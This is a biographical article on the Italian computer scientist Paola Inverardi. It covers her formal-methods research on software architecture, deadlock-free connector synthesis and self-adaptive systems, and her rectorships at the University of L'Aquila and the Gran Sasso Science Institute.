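# Paola Inverardi: software architecture researcher, university rector and advocate of digital ethics

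## Education, first research posts and the move to L'Aquila, 1981–2013

Paola Inverardi is an Italian computer scientist. Since September 2022 she has been rector (the elected academic head) of the Gran Sasso Science Institute (GSSI), a public graduate school and research institute in L'Aquila, central Italy. When the institute opened its academic year on 4 December 2026, Giancarli (2026), in *L'AQUILA*, quoted her on "ten years of great growth". Before joining GSSI, she was a professor at the University of L'Aquila for 28 years, including six as its rector.

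### Pisa, 1981–1994

Inverardi took her laurea, the Italian university degree, at the University of Pisa in February 1981, summa cum laude. The laurea was then one long course, not yet divided into a three-year first degree and a two-year second one, so it is closer to a master's than to a bachelor's; a University of Pisa professor who took the same degree in 1984 translates it as a master's. Her subject was Scienze dell'Informazione ("information sciences"), the Italian name for computer science at the time. According to the University of Pisa's *History of computer science in Pisa*, Pisa started Italy's first degree course in the subject in 1969–70, and the country's first doctorate came only in 1982 or 1983 (the page gives both years). An Italian graduate of 1981 who wanted to do research at home therefore went straight into a laboratory. Inverardi's CVs list only honorary doctorates.

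Inverardi's first laboratory was the DIDAU research centre in Pisa, which belonged to the Italian computer maker Olivetti. She joined soon after graduating, in a team that took part in Italy's first national project on computer science, according to *Paola Inverardi* (Inverardi, 2012), a CV that gives the fullest account of these years. The project was probably the Progetto Finalizzato Informatica, a programme of the National Research Council (CNR), the country's main public research body. *Storia dell'informatica italiana* (Agosti and Cantoni, 2025) records that the programme ran from 1976 into the first half of the 1980s. The computer scientist Ugo Montanari chaired a branch of it whose aims included building a prototype local network, and *Software engineering* (Gnesi, 2008) describes his close cooperation with Olivetti in the same period.

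In 1984 she moved to the CNR's institute for information processing in Pisa, the IEI, and stayed for ten years. The IEI had grown out of the centre that helped to build the Calcolatrice Elettronica Pisana, one of the first computers designed and built in Italy. Her first publications date from her time there, and dblp, the standard bibliography of computer science, lists 32 papers by her from 1985 to 1994.

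Their field is software engineering, which studies how to build programs that do what their users need, at a tolerable cost, and that other people can still change years later. Large programs are built from components, each with an interface that specifies what it accepts and what it returns. A team can use a component, often one written by somebody else, without reading its code. Software architecture is the plan that sets out which components a system has, which of them communicate, and by what rules.

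Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing a system precisely enough to prove or check how it will behave. Suppose an online shop has one component for stock and another for payments. The stock component waits for the message "paid" before it reserves an item and sends "reserved". The payments component waits for "reserved" before it charges the card and sends "paid". Although each component looks sensible alone, together they wait for each other forever, a failure called a deadlock.

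An engineer can discover this without writing either program by describing each component as three states (waiting, ready to send, finished) and listing the moves between them. The pair has nine combinations of states. A checking tool starts at the first combination and follows every possible move. Here there are none, so the tool reports a deadlock. If the stock component instead reserves first and waits for the money afterwards, the tool finds a path to the end and no deadlocks. Larger systems are harder to check because ten components with ten states each have ten billion combinations.

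Many of Inverardi's 32 papers from the Pisa years are about how the parts of a program fit together, though none has the word "architecture" in its title. The early ones approach this through Ada, a programming language that the US Department of Defense had commissioned for large systems. Fantechi, Inverardi and Lijtmaer designed and built the mechanism for exchanging messages between the machines of Cnet, a system that ran on several computers at once, and described it in *ADA as the system language* (1985). They wrote the mechanism in Ada, the same language as the applications that ran on top of it. Cnet may well have been the local network that Montanari's branch of the national project was planning, since the subject and the dates fit.

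In a second paper from that year, *Distributed system design, configuration and reconfiguration*, Inverardi (1985) asked how a programmer can describe the structure of a large distributed system within the program text, how separately started parts can share a component, and how to change a part while the system is running. For the last problem, the paper proposes a "dynamic package". The programmer declares its interface in advance, as usual, but the program determines which code implements it while running. Software that changes while it runs became one of Inverardi's main subjects some twenty years later.

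Every time a programmer compiles or links a module, the relations between modules change, and in a big project people lose track of them. Asirelli and Inverardi (1987), in *A logic database to support configuration management in ADA*, proposed storing those relations as facts in a database that can also draw inferences from them, so that a developer could work out, for example, what a change to one module affects. In related work, Fantechi, Gnesi and Inverardi translated the formal definition of Ada into an executable logic program to find out whether a language definition could also serve as a working interpreter.

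From 1988 the papers become more mathematical. Many of them concern CCS, the Calculus of Communicating Systems, a small algebra that the British computer scientist Robin Milner devised for processes that exchange signals. CCS writes an internal step, one that no outsider can see, as τ. One of its laws is

a.τ.P = a.P

To an observer, a machine that takes a coin (a), does something internally and then carries on as P is the same as one that takes a coin and carries on as P directly. The law is based on a relation called observational congruence, which holds between two descriptions if an observer cannot tell them apart, even inside a larger system. An engineer faced with the ten billion combinations can therefore replace a large description with a small one that behaves the same way, and check the small one.

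Gnesi and Inverardi (1988), in *A logic-functional approach to the execution of CCS specifications modulo behavioural equivalnces*, proposed a tool that runs CCS descriptions and uses the laws of behavioural equivalence directly as axioms, whereas other tools worked on diagrams of states. Two descriptions can be compared by treating each law as a replacement rule, simplifying both descriptions until no rule applies, and checking whether the results match. This works only if every order of simplification gives the same result. The standard procedure for guaranteeing that, called completion, adds the missing rules, but for observational congruence it never stops producing new ones. Inverardi and Monica Nesi (1990), in *A rewriting strategy to verify observational congruence*, presented a strategy for applying the rules that reduces any finite description to its simplest form without completion.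 The restriction to finite descriptions matters because most servers and controllers are meant to run indefinitely. Inverardi and Nesi took up finite-state descriptions, which can loop, in a paper that dblp dates to 1995.

By then Inverardi had left Pisa. Also in 1995, she and the American computer scientist Alexander Wolf published the paper that applied these techniques to software architecture.

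### A department in L'Aquila

In 1994 Inverardi became full professor of computer science at the University of L'Aquila, in her native city. The university had no computer science department, only a degree programme that eight computer scientists taught with help from mathematicians. Staff kept leaving, mostly for the big universities in Rome. According to her 2012 CV, Inverardi coordinated the degree programme from 1994 to 2000, and in that role she led the group and was responsible for recruitment. Her policy was to hire at the most junior research level, only in fields the group already covered (algorithms, software engineering, operational research and computational logic), and then to promote from within.

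According to her undated *Curriculum Vitae* (Inverardi), she also managed the programme's changeover to the Bologna process, the agreement by which European countries aligned their degrees. This reform split the old laurea in two.

The university set up a Department of Computer Science in 2001, with Inverardi as founding director until the end of 2007. The 2012 CV and Inverardi's current web page, *Prof. Paola Inverardi*, both give 2007 as the end date, but two other biographies give 2008: Inverardi's *Curriculum vitae di Paola Inverardi* (2011) and *Paola Inverardi*, on the site of GARR, Italy's academic computer network. By 2012 the department had 24 academic staff with an average age of 40, and according to the CV it had had no net loss of staff since 2004.

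This is a founder's account of her own department, and she credits her strategy with its success. The careers of her doctoral students support her claim about growing talent at home. Of the twelve who had finished by 2012, five were assistant professors in L'Aquila and a sixth was a postdoctoral researcher there. Hiring its own students can close a department to outside ideas, but that was a reasonable risk for a small university that had been training people for Rome.

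Alongside the directorship, she sat on the university's senate from 2001 to 2007 and presided over the board of department directors in 2006 and 2007. She co-founded a spin-off company, Beep Innovation, in 2006 and became dean of the Faculty of Mathematical, Physical and Natural Sciences in November 2008.

Five months later, on 6 April 2009, an earthquake devastated L'Aquila. Inverardi served on the emergency commission set up by the senate. In 2010 she chaired the congress of AICA, the Italian computing association, which met in L'Aquila to discuss how information technology could help rebuild the city. From April 2012 she led Ricostruire ("to rebuild"), a technology-transfer project with a budget of two million euros, half of it from the Ministry for Economic Development.

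Her deanship ended in 2012. The office was disappearing anyway, because a law of December 2010 closed Italy's university faculties and gave their teaching duties to the departments, as Agosti and Cantoni explain. She also directed DISIM, L'Aquila's department of information engineering, computer science and mathematics, at some point before becoming rector in October 2013.

### Conferences and journals

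Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where committees of researchers review full papers and reject most of them. The programme chair runs that selection and so has a good deal of influence over what the field reads; the general chair is responsible for the event as a whole. Inverardi lists these posts in the 2012 CV:

| Year | Meeting | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Workshop on software architecture in analysis and testing | Co-chair |
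| 2000 | IWSSD, on software specification and design | Co-chair |
| 2002 | WOSP, on software performance | General chair and programme co-chair |
| 2003 | ESEC/FSE, the joint European and American software engineering conference, Helsinki | Programme chair |
| 2008 | FASE, on fundamental approaches to software engineering, Budapest | Programme co-chair |
| 2008 | ASE, on automated software engineering, L'Aquila | General chair |
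| 2009 | ICSE, the International Conference on Software Engineering, Vancouver | Programme co-chair |

ICSE is the field's flagship conference. Inverardi had already co-chaired its education track, in 2006 according to her CV and in 2005 according to the proceedings listed in dblp.

Inverardi served on several conference steering committees, which handle matters such as choosing future chairs and venues. She joined the committee for ESEC, the European half of ESEC/FSE, in 2001 and chaired it from 2003 to 2011. She served on the WOSP committee from 2002 to 2006, chairing it for part of that time. By September 2011 she was chairing the ICSE committee, and she still held that post in October 2012, according to Academia Europaea's *Paola Inverardi*. From July 2005 to July 2009 she was on the executive committee of SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery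 (ACM), the main international society for computing.

Inverardi was an associate editor of *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* until December 2007 and of *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, where she was still serving in 2012. In her 2011 CV, she describes these two as the reference journals for the field. An associate editor finds reviewers for a submitted paper and weighs their reports. She held the same role at Springer's *Computing*, and later at *Computer Science Review* and *SN Computer Science*.

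### Doctoral students

Inverardi's first doctoral student, Henry Muccini, finished in 2002, and eleven more followed in the next ten years. She now lists 18 former students on her web page. Four are full professors: Muccini and Massimo Tivoli at the University of L'Aquila, Patrizio Pelliccione at GSSI and Mauro Caporuscio at Linnaeus University in Sweden. Another nine hold academic posts, from postdoctoral researcher to associate professor. The remaining five work at Amazon, Ericsson, the IT company Cegeka, the Bank of Italy and the Ministry of Justice.

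Half of the 18 now work in L'Aquila, six at the university and three at GSSI. Monica Nesi, co-author of the CCS papers, belongs to an earlier generation. Inverardi supervised her master's-level thesis, and Nesi too later took a post at L'Aquila.

Many of the doctoral students became long-term co-authors of Inverardi's, and dblp shows them working with her in different areas of her later research. Muccini worked with her on testing programs against their architecture, Pelliccione on checking the architecture itself, Antinisca Di Marco on predicting a system's speed from its design, and Tivoli, Marco Autili and Romina Spalazzese on generating the software that lets mismatched components communicate.

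## Research on software architecture, components and self-adaptive systems

In the early 1990s, engineers usually drew software architectures as boxes joined by lines. These drawings show which components exchange messages but not in what order, so engineers cannot check them for deadlocks. In *Formal Specification and Analysis of Software Architectures Using the Chemical Abstract Machine*, Inverardi and Wolf (1995) replaced the drawings with rules that an engineer can follow step by step.

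### Architectures as chemical reactions

Jean-Pierre Banâtre and Daniel Le Métayer had already devised the chemical metaphor for parallel programming, and Gérard Berry and Gérard Boudol had turned it into the Chemical Abstract Machine (CHAM), which theorists used to define programming languages and calculi such as CCS. Inverardi and Wolf's contribution was to apply the CHAM to the design of particular systems. Their case study was a compiler, which translates source text into machine code in several phases, and they described two architectures for it.

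In a CHAM description, a molecule is a term that represents one component and what it can do next. A solution is the collection of all the molecules at one moment, so it describes the state of the whole system. Reaction rules define which molecules can react and what they turn into. When no rule applies, the solution is inert.

By 2000 the University of Colorado, where Wolf worked, was teaching the method to software engineering students. Anderson (2000), in *Lecture 22*, used a server that offers a piece of data and a client that wants it. Slightly simplified, the starting solution is

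serve ⋄ Server, request ⋄ Client

The leftmost item in each molecule is the action for which the component is ready. One rule lets the two react:

serve ⋄ p₁, request ⋄ p₂ → p₁ ⋄ serve, p₂ ⋄ request

Here p₁ and p₂ stand for any components. The reaction moves both actions to the right end, so neither component is ready any more. A second rule, p ⋄ c → c ⋄ p, brings an action c back to the front, and the exchange can start again.

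In *Uncovering architectural mismatch in component behavior* (1999), Compare, Inverardi and Wolf tried the method on a system with a real fault, the Compressing Proxy. Its designers had combined two existing programs, the CERN web server and the compression program gzip, to speed up web browsing over slow networks. The server is a chain of filters, each of which pushes data into the next whether or not the next has requested it, while gzip reads from a pipe when it is ready. The designers therefore put an adaptor between the two programs, which passed data to gzip until the data ran out and then read the compressed version back.

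This could deadlock. If gzip's internal buffer fills up, it stops reading and tries to output what it has compressed so far, while the adaptor is still trying to send it more data.

In the CHAM description, i(n) means input on channel n and o(n) means output on it. The adaptor, AD, receives web data on channel 1 and sends it to gzip, GZ, on channel 2. gzip answers on channel 3. Once the first piece of data has reached gzip, the two molecules are

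endₒ ⋄ AD ⋄ i(1) ⋄ o(2)

endᵢ ⋄ o(3) ⋄ endₒ ⋄ GZ ⋄ i(2)

The markers endₒ and endᵢ are points at which a component can stop sending or stop reading. One rule lets gzip stop reading on its own, as it does when the buffer is full. Another lets the adaptor send again instead of stopping. After both rules, the molecules are

o(2) ⋄ endₒ ⋄ AD ⋄ i(1)

o(3) ⋄ endₒ ⋄ GZ ⋄ i(2) ⋄ endᵢ

Both components now offer only output. Communication needs an input and an output on the same channel, so neither can proceed.

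Compare and colleagues proved that this architecture has exactly two sets of deadlock states, this one and its mirror image, in which both components wait to read. They also used a tool to generate every reachable state, and it found two with no way out. To correct the system, they split the adaptor into two parallel halves, one to send data to gzip and one to read from it. They proved that the new version cannot deadlock, because whether gzip is waiting to read or to write, one of the halves can do the opposite. A further proof rules out livelock, in which a system runs forever without getting anything done.

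A CHAM description can also be used to check properties involving data. In *Model Checking of CHAM Descriptions of Software Architectures*, Corradini and Inverardi described a sender that puts requests for services into a buffer and a receiver that takes them out. They wrote the desired properties in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "at some future moment" and "until". One formula requires the receiver to perform only services the sender has already put in the buffer, and they showed that the architecture satisfies it.

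The proxy is a small example, and Compare and colleagues acknowledge that they knew where the fault was before they began. Their description also ignores the size of the data, so it allows the adaptor to keep feeding gzip forever. If a system has infinitely many states, no tool can list them all, and the engineer has to write the proofs by hand. Even for a finite system, the list of states is more useful for finding a deadlock than for working out a repair, because a numbered state is hard to trace back to a part of the design.

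In *A Classification and Comparison Framework for Software Architecture Description Languages*, Medvidovic and Taylor (2000) classed CHAM as a formal theory on which an architecture description language can rest, not as such a language itself. They required a language to describe components, connectors and their configuration explicitly. The proxy supports their view, since the links between its components exist only as channel numbers inside the molecules, which leaves an engineer no separate connector to study or replace.

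Inverardi is described on her web page as among the first to connect formal methods systematically with software architecture, the field for which the ACM later made her a fellow. David Luckham and colleagues were doing similar work, and their paper on Rapide, a language for simulating architectures, appeared in the same journal issue as her paper with Wolf.

### Generating the coordinator

The designers of the proxy rewrote their adaptor by hand. From 2001 Inverardi and her co-authors worked on generating such components automatically. By then companies were assembling software from components they had bought, using technologies such as Microsoft's COM. In *Connectors synthesis for deadlock-free component based architectures*, Inverardi and Scriboni (2001) pointed out that these technologies ensure one component can call another, but all leave problems in how the components behave together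 at run time.

The remedy is a connector, a piece of software that all the messages pass through. For example, two programs, A and B, might both need a printer and a scanner. A takes the printer first, B takes the scanner first, and each releases both devices when it has finished. Each program is a state machine with three states, in which it holds nothing, its first device, or both devices. Of the nine combinations of states, only six are possible, because the other three would have both programs holding the same device.

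| State | A holds | B holds | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | nothing | A takes printer (to 2); B takes scanner (to 3) |
| 2 | printer | nothing | A takes scanner (to 4); B takes scanner (to 6) |
| 3 | nothing | scanner | B takes printer (to 5); A takes printer (to 6) |
| 4 | both | nothing | A releases both (to 1) |
| 5 | nothing | both | B releases both (to 1) |
| 6 | printer | scanner | none |

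State 6 is the deadlock, so the method deletes it and the two moves that lead to it. In a larger system, this can leave another state with no outgoing moves, so the method keeps deleting backwards until every remaining state has at least one. The resulting graph is the coordinator's program. If A has the printer and B requests the scanner, the coordinator holds B's request until A has released both devices.

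Neither program needs to be changed, which matters when a company has bought a component and has no access to its code. However, some time is lost because the coordinator makes B wait in state 2, even though the scanner is free. In this example, A and B never work at the same time.

*Deadlock-free software architectures for COM/DCOM Applications* (Inverardi and Tivoli, 2003) uses a two-person version of the dining philosophers as its example. In this classic puzzle, people around a table each need two forks and share them with their neighbours. Inverardi and Tivoli solved a COM version with a generated connector, without modifying the COM servers. *Automatic failures-free connector synthesis* (Inverardi and Tivoli, 2004) extended the approach to other failures, including livelock, and to properties that the engineer specifies for the finished system.

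A single coordinator is awkward when the components run on different machines, because every message has to travel through it. Inverardi, Tivoli and Autili (2005), in *Synthesis of correct and distributed adaptors for component-based systems*, therefore used the central model to derive a filter for each component. Together, the filters enforce the same behaviour using local information. Autili, Inverardi and Tivoli (2007), in *SYNTHESIS*, turned the research into a tool that generates wrappers around the components. Together, the wrappers prevent deadlocks and allow only the interactions the engineer has specified. The tool supported COM and its Java rival, Enterprise JavaBeans.

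Three of Inverardi's former students continued developing the idea without her. In *Synthesis of decentralized and concurrent adaptors for correctly assembling distributed component-based systems*, Autili, Mostarda and colleagues (2008) began by acknowledging that the group's centralised adaptor was not always suitable for distributed systems.

Deleting paths works only if the components already use the same messages. If a client sends "order" and then "pay", but the shop's server expects a single message, "purchase", no path through the combined system gets the customer a book. The connector has to translate by collecting the two messages and then sending the one. Somebody must also tell the tool that "order" plus "pay" means "purchase", because the state machines contain only labels. Autili, Inverardi, Spalazzese, Tivoli and Filippo Mignosi studied such connectors in *Automated synthesis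 of application-layer connectors from automata-based specifications*, published in the *Journal of Computer and System Sciences* in 2019. "Application layer" refers to the messages that programs exchange, not how a network carries the bytes.

All this depends on exploring the components' combined states, whose number multiplies with every component added. The 2005 method reduces the load on the running system by splitting a finished coordinator into filters, but it still has to build the central model first.

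The more practical weakness is that the models can be wrong. If B keeps the scanner after a paper jam and its model omits this, the coordinator is correct only for the model, not for the real program. An engineer who did not write B may discover the error only when the system stops.

### Predicting speed from a design

A system can be free of deadlocks and still be too slow to use. Developers usually discover this by building the system and measuring it, when changing the architecture is already expensive. *Model-Based Software Performance Analysis* (Cortellessa, Di Marco and Inverardi, 2011) is a textbook on predicting a system's speed before the code exists. It begins with the basics of performance and ends with methods that transform a design model into a performance model.

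The designer adds numbers to the architecture diagrams, such as how often requests arrive and how long each component takes to handle one. A transformation turns the annotated diagrams into a performance model, often a network of queues in which requests wait in line at each component. Solving the network gives the response times.

For a single queue this takes one line. Suppose requests reach an online shop at random moments, at an average rate of λ = 8 per second. The server needs 0.1 seconds for each on average, with random variation, so it can handle μ = 10 per second. In the simplest standard model the average response time is

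T = 1 / (μ − λ) = 1 / (10 − 8) = 0.5 seconds

The server is idle a fifth of the time, yet a typical customer waits four times as long as the work itself takes. Increasing traffic by an eighth, to 9 requests per second, doubles T to one second.

Inverardi also used queues to model the multi-phase compiler. In a slide from one of her talks, *Multiphase compiler concurrent architecture*, the phases form a network of queues, and each buffer between them holds one item. A phase that finishes an item when the next buffer is full has to keep the item and stop working. This blocking makes the network much harder to solve than a single queue, and the slide specifies an approximate solution.

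The weak point is again the input. If the shop's server actually needs 0.12 seconds per request, it can handle only 8.33 requests per second, and the response time is 3 seconds. A 20% error in the estimate has made the predicted response time wrong by a factor of six. Busy systems are the most sensitive to such errors, and they are also the systems whose performance designers most want to predict.

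Researchers proposed many transformations from design models to performance models, but Brosig, Meier and colleagues found no detailed comparison of the transformations' accuracy and efficiency, which made it hard to choose one. They set out to provide that comparison in *Quantitative Evaluation of Model-Driven Performance Analysis and Simulation of Component-based Architectures*.

### Systems that change while running

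Estimates also go out of date when traffic rises, a network connection drops or a phone moves from Wi-Fi to a mobile network. A self-adaptive system monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. The standard design, which IBM researchers popularised in the early 2000s, is a loop of monitoring, analysis, planning and execution.

Suppose the shop has promised to respond within a second, and its traffic rises to 9.5 requests per second. The monitoring step records the arrivals and a response time that has risen to 2 seconds. The analysis step compares this with the promised time and checks that the rise is more than a momentary spike. The planning step identifies a remedy: leaving out the product recommendations would cut the work per request to 0.08 seconds, and the queue formula then predicts a response time of a third of a second. The execution step switches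 to the plainer page, and the loop starts again.

Inverardi helped to set the research agenda for self-adaptive systems. In January 2008 she was one of five organisers of a seminar on them at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The seminar led to a research roadmap, Cheng, de Lemos and colleagues (2009), published in *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems*, with the five organisers as lead authors and 24 participants as co-authors. It mainly reviews the state of the art and lists open problems in modelling, requirements, engineering and assurance (giving good reasons to trust the system). Aston University's research portal lists 868 citations of it. Because the roadmap has 29 authors, it is impossible to tell which ideas were Inverardi's. Her Academia Europaea entry includes the adaptation of mobile applications among her own interests.

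She was also a co-author, though not an organiser, of the second roadmap (de Lemos, Giese and colleagues, 2013), in *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems*. It concentrates on four topics, including how to verify a system while it runs, rather than surveying the whole field again.

A proof that a system cannot deadlock holds only for a particular set of components and rules. A system with ten optional features has 1,024 possible configurations, and a component it picks up over the network may not have existed when the designers did their checks. Inverardi's 1985 "dynamic package" let a running program choose which code to use behind an interface declared in advance. The interface guarantees that the calls fit, but not that the new code sends its messages in an order the other components can handle.

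Some of the checking therefore has to happen at run time. Before a switch, the system can check that the new combination is free of deadlocks and has any other required properties, which in Inverardi's later work include respect for the user's moral preferences. The system has far less time for this than a designer does. An overnight search through billions of states is too slow for a shop with customers waiting, so the system has to check only the parts that change or choose among configurations checked beforehand.

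The switch itself can cause errors. If the old payment component has just charged a card and the new one has no record of it, the customer may pay twice, even though each configuration is correct by itself. A monitor can check for such errors after the change, but it can only report a second charge once the shop has made it.

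## Rector in L'Aquila and at the Gran Sasso Science Institute, public appointments and honours, 2013–2026

Inverardi won the election for rector of the University of L'Aquila in 2013 and took office on 1 October. Four and a half years after the earthquake, some courses still met in industrial sheds and students paid no fees. The university depended on an emergency agreement with the research ministry, and that agreement was due to run out at the end of 2014.

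### The University of L'Aquila, 2013–2019

In *L'Università degli Studi dell'Aquila*, presented at the opening of the academic year on 16 November 2015, Inverardi (2015) described the earthquake's effects on the university and her decisions since taking office. In 2008–09 the university had 22,674 students, 657 teaching staff and 554 technical, administrative and library staff. The earthquake killed 55 of its students and left it with no usable buildings or equipment. (A presentation by the Gran Sasso Science Institute gives 54 students, among 309 deaths in total.) Teaching resumed about a month later in makeshift quarters scattered around the area. In 2015 some repairs had still not begun, and Inverardi put the funding for restoring damaged property at only 40 million euros.

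The ministry's agreement, which began in 2009, waived fees and rents and froze the university's state grant. The freeze protected L'Aquila while, by Inverardi's count, Italian universities lost almost a billion euros and 10,000 researchers. L'Aquila had also fallen behind other universities in applying new national rules on courses and staffing. When the agreement ended, the university had to bring back fees and catch up with the rules at about the same time.

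The fees caused the louder dispute. On 22 July 2014 the academic senate approved a proposal under which every student would pay a first instalment of 300 euros and a regional charge of 156 euros. Students would also pay a contribution based on their ISEE, an official measure of household income and assets. This contribution was 220 euros for an ISEE of up to 21,000 euros and rose to 900 euros at 53,000. The poorest students would pay a total of 676 euros a year and the richest 1,356, before any merit discount.

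The student union Unione degli Universitari (UDU) objected the next day in a press release, *Tasse Univaq, aumenti del 1000% per i più deboli* ("fees up 1000% for the weakest"). Before the earthquake, a student with an ISEE of zero had paid a few tens of euros. Such a student's fees could rise by up to 1,000%, compared with 26% for a student with an ISEE of 40,000. The union also argued that the proposal was illegal, because a 2012 law allowed fees for households below 40,000 euros to rise only with inflation, which had been 9.6% since 2008. Its representatives voted against the proposal, walked out of the senate and threatened to go to the regional administrative court if the university's board approved it.

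UDU blamed Inverardi, arguing that she had wanted limits on enrolment and was now making poorer students cover the income those limits would lose. By the union's figures, the university had previously collected 13.7 million euros from about 26,000 students, and the new system was meant to raise 14 to 18 million from about 20,000. The average per student would rise from roughly 530 euros to between 700 and 900.

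Inverardi defended the fees in the 2015 speech, without mentioning the union. She said they depended on household income, with discounts for merit and for exams passed, and concessions for students in hardship. The university had exempted 2,482 students from the second instalment because of their income and merit, and another 1,317 because they held scholarships, together about a fifth of all students. This addressed only part of the complaint. In the senate's proposal, the flat first instalment and the regional charge made up two thirds of what the poorest students owed, and exemption from the second instalment did not reduce either.

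Her case on enrolment was stronger. She and UDU agreed that numbers had dropped sharply when the university capped admissions to four degree courses, but disagreed about whether she had a choice. National rules require a minimum number of teachers for each course, and those four did not have enough. In 2014–15 L'Aquila had 40 students for every teacher, while other universities with up to 30,000 students averaged 28.7. The gap had been smaller in 2006–07, at 32 against 24.5. The state also restricted the replacement of retired staff, so she could not simply hire more teachers, and UDU did not explain where they would come from.

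Other decisions were not hers to make. In July 2014 the city councillor Emanuele Imprudente protested that L'Aquila's places for new medical students had fallen from 140 to 98, while those at the rival university in Chieti had risen from 170 to 180. Imprudente (2014) blamed the regional president and the mayor, not the rector.

If 3,799 students were about a fifth of the total, the university had around 19,000 in 2015, some 16% fewer than before the earthquake. The caps, the new fees and the cut in medicine came close together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Inverardi pointed out that the smaller intake had better school grades and was progressing faster through its exams. Some of that would have happened without any improvement in the teaching, because a free university attracts people who enrol without seriously planning to study, and limits on admission tend to keep out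 weaker applicants.

Her meetings with the ministry, which the union had also complained had produced nothing, eventually led to a new agreement for 2015–2017. It kept the budget close to its earlier level while L'Aquila returned to the national system in stages. UDU had been asking for a gradual transition like this since October 2013, but wanted one for students' fees as well.

With the budget secure, Inverardi doubled the university's own spending on doctorates and research fellowships. She also doubled the budget for helping students choose a course and finish it on time. In November 2014 the university volunteered for a trial inspection by ANVUR, the national agency that evaluates universities and research, and inspectors examined ten of its courses. A year later the university had seven international master's programmes and was coordinating a European project that enabled Syrians to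 study at universities in the partner countries.

The university left the last industrial sheds in 2015, and its teaching returned to three permanent sites. Economics moved into part of a former juvenile prison beside the historic centre after negotiations with the Ministry of Justice, the state property agency and the city. The university still had to acquire the rest of the complex.

Inverardi wanted the university to take an active part in rebuilding the city. Several times she quoted a July 2009 analysis in which the OECD called the university "the city's key comparative advantage". Under her, the university set up a permanent forum with the city and the region and looked for paid work that students could combine with their courses. One group of students helped local lawyers switch to electronic court filing, and demand grew so much that the students considered starting a company.

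In the same speech, she argued that excellence is by definition a small percentage and that pursuing it is the job of Italy's selective graduate schools, while a mass university should give a good education to a growing number of people. Italy had the lowest share of graduates in Europe among people in their early thirties. She thought the country's real problem was that it trained too few researchers and graduates overall, even though it could train outstanding researchers.

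Her term ended on 30 September 2019. She could not stand again, because the 2010 law that abolished the faculties also limits rectors to a single six-year term. In June 2019, Edoardo Alesse defeated Carlo Masciocchi in the election to succeed her. In *Elezione Rettore dell'Aquila*, Lelio De Santis (2019), a party group leader on the city council, praised the courtesy of the contest and gave the outgoing rector credit for it. He was writing to congratulate everyone involved, so his note is better evidence of her standing in the city than of how well the university had done.

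### The Gran Sasso Science Institute

Three years later Inverardi became head of the Gran Sasso Science Institute (GSSI), which teaches only doctoral students. GSSI belongs to a small group of selective Italian universities with special status, of which the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa is the best known.

Inverardi had helped to propose the Gran Sasso Science Institute. On 3 July 2009, three months after the earthquake, the OECD and the Italian finance ministry held a workshop on reviving L'Aquila's economy. The OECD report that followed included a plan by Inverardi, then dean of sciences, and her colleagues Roberto Aloisio, Eugenio Coccia and Pierangelo Marcati for a research centre in physics, mathematics and chemistry. The centre would have been based at the National Institute for Nuclear Physics (INFN) Gran Sasso laboratories outside the city and affiliated with the university's School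 of Sciences.

In 2012 parliament created the Gran Sasso Science Institute (GSSI) as an experimental doctoral school under INFN, with Coccia as director. Inverardi's CV lists her as a member of its founding committee. The school opened in the 2013–14 academic year with 36 students. Enrico Letta, then prime minister, told them in a message (*Messaggio del Presidente del Consiglio Enrico Letta per l'inaugurazione dell'anno accademico*) that half of the applications had come from abroad. In 2016 GSSI became an independent university and began to run its own doctoral courses. Chemistry had been dropped from the original plan, and computer science and regional economics had joined physics and mathematics.

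Inverardi won the election for rector in 2022, and her appointment took effect on 12 September. If GSSI follows the six-year rule, her term will end in September 2028.

The Gran Sasso Science Institute (GSSI) was much smaller than the University of L'Aquila. According to the presentation, which dates from her time in office, GSSI had 194 doctoral students and 72 professors and researchers, or fewer than three students for each member of the academic staff. The University of L'Aquila had 40 students per staff member in 2015. Doctoral students need much closer supervision than undergraduates, so the two ratios do not measure the same work, but they show how different her second rectorate was from her first. People from abroad made up 38% of GSSI's students and postdoctoral researchers.

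GSSI has won more than 64 million euros in competitive grants since 2016. Several of the successes it advertises are the work of particular scientists and have little to do with who was rector. Marica Branchesi, Coccia and Jan Harms took part in the research on gravitational waves that led to a Nobel Prize in 2017, five years before Inverardi arrived. According to Giancarli (2026), in *GSSI L'Aquila*, Branchesi, the social scientist Simona Iammarino and the mathematician Alessia Nota each lead a partnership that won more than a million euros in October 2026 from the research ministry's programme for projects of national interest.

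A fifth doctoral course, on technologies for space missions and radiation detection, began in 2023, during Inverardi's term. Of the 54 doctoral students who arrived in autumn 2026, Giancarli counted only four on the space course, compared with 14 in computer science, 13 each in astroparticle physics and mathematics, and ten in regional science and economic geography. The total intake was 50% larger than the first one in 2013.

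Outside assessments of GSSI have been good. It came first in mathematics and computer science in an earlier national research evaluation, which almost certainly covered work from before Inverardi's arrival. A newer report by ANVUR became public in July 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Abruzzo* quotes a speaker named Santangelo, probably the regional politician Roberto Santangelo, as saying that ANVUR had highlighted the quality of GSSI's training and its support for young researchers' careers. He also said that GSSI was second only to the Scuola Normale among the universities with special status.

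Second place is impressive for an institute that had been independent for ten years, whereas the Scuola Normale dates from 1810. But GSSI's own map of the group shows only seven institutions. Santangelo was also promoting the region, and he gave no scores to show how far apart the schools were. The evaluation probably covers research from 2020 to 2024, and Inverardi was rector for less than half of that time.

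The same caution applies to the "ten years of great growth" she described at the opening of the academic year on 4 December 2026. The ten years start with independence in 2016, and she has led GSSI for a little over four of them. The guest speaker, Roberto Viola, heads the European Commission's department for digital policy. Giancarli reported that Viola wanted European research to stay independent but also to work more closely with industry, so that Europe would manage data as well as produce it. Viola called GSSI a pearl of the city's rebirth after the earthquake.

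### Public appointments

Since 2019, her last year as rector of the University of L'Aquila, Inverardi has represented Italy on the governing board of EuroHPC, the partnership through which the European Union and participating countries buy and run supercomputers. She joined the board of the academic network GARR the same year. She was previously a national delegate to the information technology committee of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014–2020.

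In 2021, when Italy chaired the G20, she was the research ministry's sherpa, the official who negotiates the texts before ministers meet to approve them. She also advised the ministry on its research strategy for the G20.

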